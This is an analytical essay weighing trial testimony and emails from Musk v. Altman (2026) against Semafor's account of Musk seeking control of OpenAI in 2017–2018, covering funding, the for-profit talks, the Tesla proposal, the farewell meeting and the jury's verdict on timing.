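OpenAI's long-term needs were far larger than Musk's gifts. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000, which he estimated would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Musk's gifts, at $20 million a year, would have covered that. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially afterward, and thought AGI might take nearly $10 billion worth of hardware. When the founders told Musk in November that they would eventually need to raise $10 billion, he said donors would "run to the hills". At his old rate, he would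 have needed 500 years to give that much. They had all already been discussing a for-profit company since July, before Musk cut off the money.

Semafor's argument is stronger if it rests on the unpaid guarantee rather than on the gifts that stopped. The nonprofit's contributions through 2020 fell about $867 million short of $1 billion. If Musk had covered that, OpenAI would have had nearly as much extra money as Microsoft invested in July 2019, with no investors to repay. It might have put off the Microsoft deal for several years, but by the founders' estimates it would still have needed far more money eventually.

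On 26 December 2018, nine days after Altman's reassuring message, Musk wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. At that rate, the entire $1 billion would have lasted less than a year. The e-mail is also hard to reconcile with his later complaint about the for-profit arm, because he had already told the founders that he did not believe donors would give such sums.

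Musk's departure may have helped to create the for-profit arm by ending the deadlock over control, a reason unrelated to his donations. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk resigned, Altman shared plans for a new commercial venture with Microsoft. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans", according to the judge's *Order*. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit arm at the end of August, and Musk did not reply. The speed of these moves is more consistent with the end of the deadlock than with a slow loss of income.

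## What Musk and his co-founders have said in public and under oath

### How the public accounts changed

OpenAI has given two public explanations for Musk's departure. In 2018 it wrote that he was leaving to avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla. By the time of the trial, it was telling reporters that he left because he could not assume total control, and that he was suing out of "jealousy, regret for walking away from OpenAI" and a wish to derail a competitor (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). OpenAI declined to comment on Semafor's similar account in March 2023 and began to argue for it a year later, after Musk had sued. Both explanations may be true, but in 2018 the company left out what it now treats as the main reason.

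Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, then filed a new one in federal court and added Microsoft as a defendant, as Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) reported. He accused his co-founders throughout of taking a charity and making themselves rich with it. The day before he testified, he was still posting that "Scam Altman and Greg Stockman stole a charity", Wang noted. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rebuked him for his posts, and he agreed to limit them.

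In 2025 Musk made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI, according to Bloomberg. The offer does not prove that he tried to take over the company in 2018, and Altman suggested that Musk was only trying to slow down a competitor.

### Musk: "initial control would make sense"

Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk testified for more than seven hours between 28 and 30 April. His lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him about a 2017 proposal to give him majority control of a new for-profit company, and Musk agreed that the founders had considered it. Bloomberg reported that Musk said "it seems like initial control would make sense" because he was providing "almost all the money". He added that he would have lost control over time as more investors came in.

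This is the most valuable testimony on the takeover question, because it hurt his own case. Musk was asking the court to punish his co-founders for building a business on top of a charity, and he admitted that he had been ready to own most of such a business. But he could hardly have denied it, because OpenAI had published the e-mails long before, and Molo presumably wanted jurors to hear it in answer to a friendly question. The testimony also concerns 2017, while Semafor's article gives the date as early 2018. And "almost all the money" overstated his share, which he had put at 70% in November 2017.

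According to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, Musk compared OpenAI with Tesla to show that his control would have faded, saying his Tesla stake had fallen from a majority to around 15%. The comparison helps him less than he seems to have thought, because the fall took about two decades and he still runs Tesla.

Musk also called the for-profit talks "brainstorming", which understates how far they went. By mid-September 2017 he had proposed how many directors he and the other founders would appoint, and his money manager had registered a company. Musk acknowledged the registration but said the company turned out not to be needed.

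Musk recalled some discussion of himself and Altman as co-chairs, but when asked who would be chief executive he answered, "I don't recall," according to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. Brockman testified that Musk at first seemed open to Altman having the job, but that in the end "he said people needed to know he was in charge", Wang reported. Brockman's account is much better supported, because he and Sutskever had written almost the same thing to Musk in September 2017, before there was any lawsuit.

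Musk blamed Altman for the collapse of the talks. He said Altman first supported the proposal and then persuaded Brockman and Sutskever to oppose it. Altman may well have lobbied them, but their "Honest Thoughts" e-mail also questioned his motives, which suggests they weren't simply following his lead.

### Brockman and the meeting of August 2017

Brockman testified on 4 and 5 May. He described a meeting of the founders in late August 2017 to discuss the new for-profit company. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Musk had just given each of his co-founders a Tesla Model 3, which Brockman took as an attempt to win them over while Musk and Altman competed for their support. Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla as a friendly gesture in return. When the others told Musk that they would not give him full control, he said "I decline" and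 walked out.

Brockman testified, "I actually thought he was going to hit me," according to AFP's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). AFP also wrote that Musk had "physically threatened him", which goes further than the words it quoted. Wang, reporting the same testimony, wrote that Musk got up and stormed around the table.

Musk's reply to Zilis's notes of 28 August makes a quarrel at about that time easy to believe. The terms on offer may also have annoyed him. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that the first proposal for a for-profit, made that same month, would have split the shares equally among the four founders, and that Musk rejected it.

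In September, after the meeting, the founders were still discussing terms that gave Musk a majority. Brockman testified that the talks dragged on for months, and the founders met again over whiskey at Musk's mansion, according to Wired's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*. An account of the walkout alone makes the refusal seem firmer and earlier than it was. In January 2018, five months after the meeting, Brockman wrote to Musk that it was an "honor to work alongside him", though he may just have been polite to a man OpenAI still needed.

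Brockman also repeated under oath OpenAI's claim that Musk wanted a large stake to pay for a city on Mars. His testimony supports the claim, though he was a defendant in the case. He also confirmed that the co-founders had considered voting Musk off the nonprofit's board and decided against it, which is consistent with his journal.

### How long Musk's control would have lasted

Altman testified on 12 May that Musk had first asked for 90% of the equity (CP24, *Musk wanted 90% of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial*, 2026). In the September 2017 text message, the demand was 50 to 60%. If Altman remembers correctly, Musk had lowered his demand by 30 to 40 percentage points by then.

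Altman's testimony about how long Musk wanted control matters more. Bloomberg reported that Altman told jurors Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman concluded that Musk "wanted to have long-term control", according to Quartz (2026). That is only Altman's belief, but the refusal to sign is consistent with Musk's behavior in 2017. He was irritated that August when his co-founders wanted a time limit, and his board plan in September did not bind him to give up control.

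Altman also said that his co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. As Altman recalled, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman called this a "particularly hair-raising" moment. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) left out the hedging and reported that, by Altman's account, Musk wanted control to pass to his children. The fuller quotation is an offhand answer to a hypothetical question, recalled nearly nine years later. Still, if Musk had expected to lose control within a few years, he might have said so.

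At least one later account differs from the e-mail it describes. According to The American Bazaar, Altman recalled an e-mail in which Musk gave OpenAI a zero percent chance of success without him, and called it "burned into my memory." But in his e-mail of December 2018, Musk tied OpenAI's chances to its execution and resources, not to himself. The newspaper did not put "without him" in quotation marks, so the error may be its own rather than Altman's.

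Sutskever, one of the three who refused Musk, testified the day before Altman. He said Musk had no quarrel with making OpenAI a for-profit company but demanded to run it and to hold more than half of its equity, according to The Mendocino Voice. Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) quoted him as saying that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

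Sutskever had little reason to favour Altman. In the same testimony he confirmed that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" for OpenAI's board, before helping to dismiss him in November 2023. He later regretted his part in the dismissal, and left OpenAI in 2024. But Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which a victory for Musk might have put at risk. The stake is less troubling because his testimony matches what he wrote to Musk in 2017.

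### The Tesla proposal

The trial also added detail about the proposal that best fits Semafor's date, that OpenAI become part of Tesla. Altman testified that Musk tried repeatedly to have Tesla absorb OpenAI. Jurors saw text messages to Altman from Sam Teller, who worked for Musk. In one, Teller wrote that Musk "remains very open to you joining the Tesla board as part of this". In another, he wrote that Musk was "committed to building a stronger AI team within Tesla" however the conversations about OpenAI went. Altman took the second message as a "lightweight threat", Lopatto reported.

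The board seat Musk offered Altman complicates Semafor's account that Musk meant to take over OpenAI and run it himself. Musk would have been in charge of the laboratory's parent company, but Altman would have had a seat on the board that supervises Musk.

Zilis had argued for the Tesla plan in her e-mails, writing that it "solves the funding issue immediately" and that the others had not grasped the "stealth advantage" of hiding OpenAI inside a car company. Her September 2017 e-mail to Birchall is better evidence on control, because it was a private message between two of Musk's own people, written while the co-founders were refusing. According to Lopatto, she wrote that she and Birchall could call the co-founders' objection stupid all they wanted, "but they are holding firm on it".

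Zilis testified on 6 May that the founders had discussed many ways of raising money, some of them crazy, but that all four had never agreed on one. She said the discussions ended in 2018 in a "weird halfway breakup", Wang reported. The other three accepted the nonprofit structure for the time being but remained interested in a for-profit company. The negotiations over shares had collapsed in September 2017, but the relationship took several more months to end, which helps to explain how Semafor's sources could have placed the whole dispute in early 2018.

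Zilis worked for three of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her concessions to OpenAI's lawyers carry weight. She said she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The lawyers also took her through documents showing that Musk had known about the for-profit arm, considered investing in it, and declined while calling himself "supportive in spirit". According to Altman, Musk refused more bluntly, saying he "would no longer invest in any startups he didn't control". That remark is revealing if Musk made it, but the only source given here is Altman's recollection.

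### The farewell meeting

Semafor reported that Musk gave a farewell speech at OpenAI about his conflict of interest and that most employees did not entirely believe him. Joshua Achiam, who was new to the staff at the time and was OpenAI's "chief futurist" by the trial, described that meeting on 13 May, the last day of testimony. Lopatto and Field (2026) date the meeting to February 2018, when Musk was leaving the organisation.

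About 50 or 60 people attended, nearly the whole staff. Altman asked Musk a few questions, and then the employees asked theirs. According to Local News Matters, Musk told them that Tesla would speed up its AI work and recruit the same engineers. He also said he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and wanted to go his own way to move faster. Several safety staff worried about a race. Achiam told Musk that racing to build AGI was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk called him a "jackass".

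Musk denied in his testimony that the exchange took place. Achiam admitted to holding more than $10 million of OpenAI equity, but his account is more believable. It was detailed, and at the next staff meeting his colleagues gave him a small trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", which they would be unlikely to have made if the exchange had never happened.

Brockman also recalled the safety argument, testifying that Musk told the staff there was no purpose in the sheep "dictating safety" if the wolves were not, AFP reported.

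These accounts confirm that Musk gave the speech, that he cited Tesla, and that some staff challenged him. They do not confirm Semafor's account of why staff reacted that way. Achiam and his colleagues were alarmed because they took Musk's plan for Tesla seriously, rather than seeing it as a cover story. Employees may have doubted that Tesla was his whole reason for leaving, but Musk had just given them a second reason, his lack of confidence in OpenAI.

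### Whose word counts as confirmation

In the second week of the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the outcome would depend on "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But Musk and the three co-founders who refused him agree that he sought majority control in 2017. They disagree about how long he meant to keep it and why the talks failed.

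Brockman and Altman had a great deal to lose, because Musk wanted the court to remove both from their posts. Local News Matters reported that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion and that he had put in no money to get it. Altman said his only stake was an indirect one through Y Combinator. Musk had interests too, including a competing AI company. After settlement talks failed just before the trial, Musk texted Brockman that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America". The judge kept the message from the jury.

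Brockman and Altman may also not be independent confirmation of Semafor's report, because either man, or people who had heard the story from them, could have been among Albergotti's eight anonymous sources. If so, their testimony to the jury in 2026, given under oath and tested by hostile cross-examination, makes the story more reliable than it was in 2023 but is not a second source. Musk's admission and Zilis's private e-mails do not have this weakness, because neither Musk nor Zilis had an obvious reason to give Semafor a story that embarrassed Musk.

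### The verdict and the appeal

The jury of nine deliberated for about two hours on 18 May and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have ignored its verdict, but she accepted it at once. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late*.

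KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Musk had two to three years to sue, depending on the claim. The jury found that he had known of the conduct he complained of as early as 2021, and he did not sue until 2024. Musk had argued that before late 2022 he only suspected his co-founders. "Thinking that someone might steal your car is not the same" as someone having stolen it, he testified.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached Musk's allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whose account of 2017 and 2018 is right, and it might not have done so even if Musk had sued in time. The jury would have had to decide whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and it could have answered either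 way without deciding whether Musk tried to take over OpenAI in early 2018.

Musk complained that the judge and jury "never actually ruled on the merits", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That was true, but in the same post he said there was "no question" his co-founders had stolen a charity, which the court had not found. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. By early December 2026, the press had reported no ruling. If he wins on the question of timing, the most likely result is a second trial, where the founders would have to go over the events of 2017 again.
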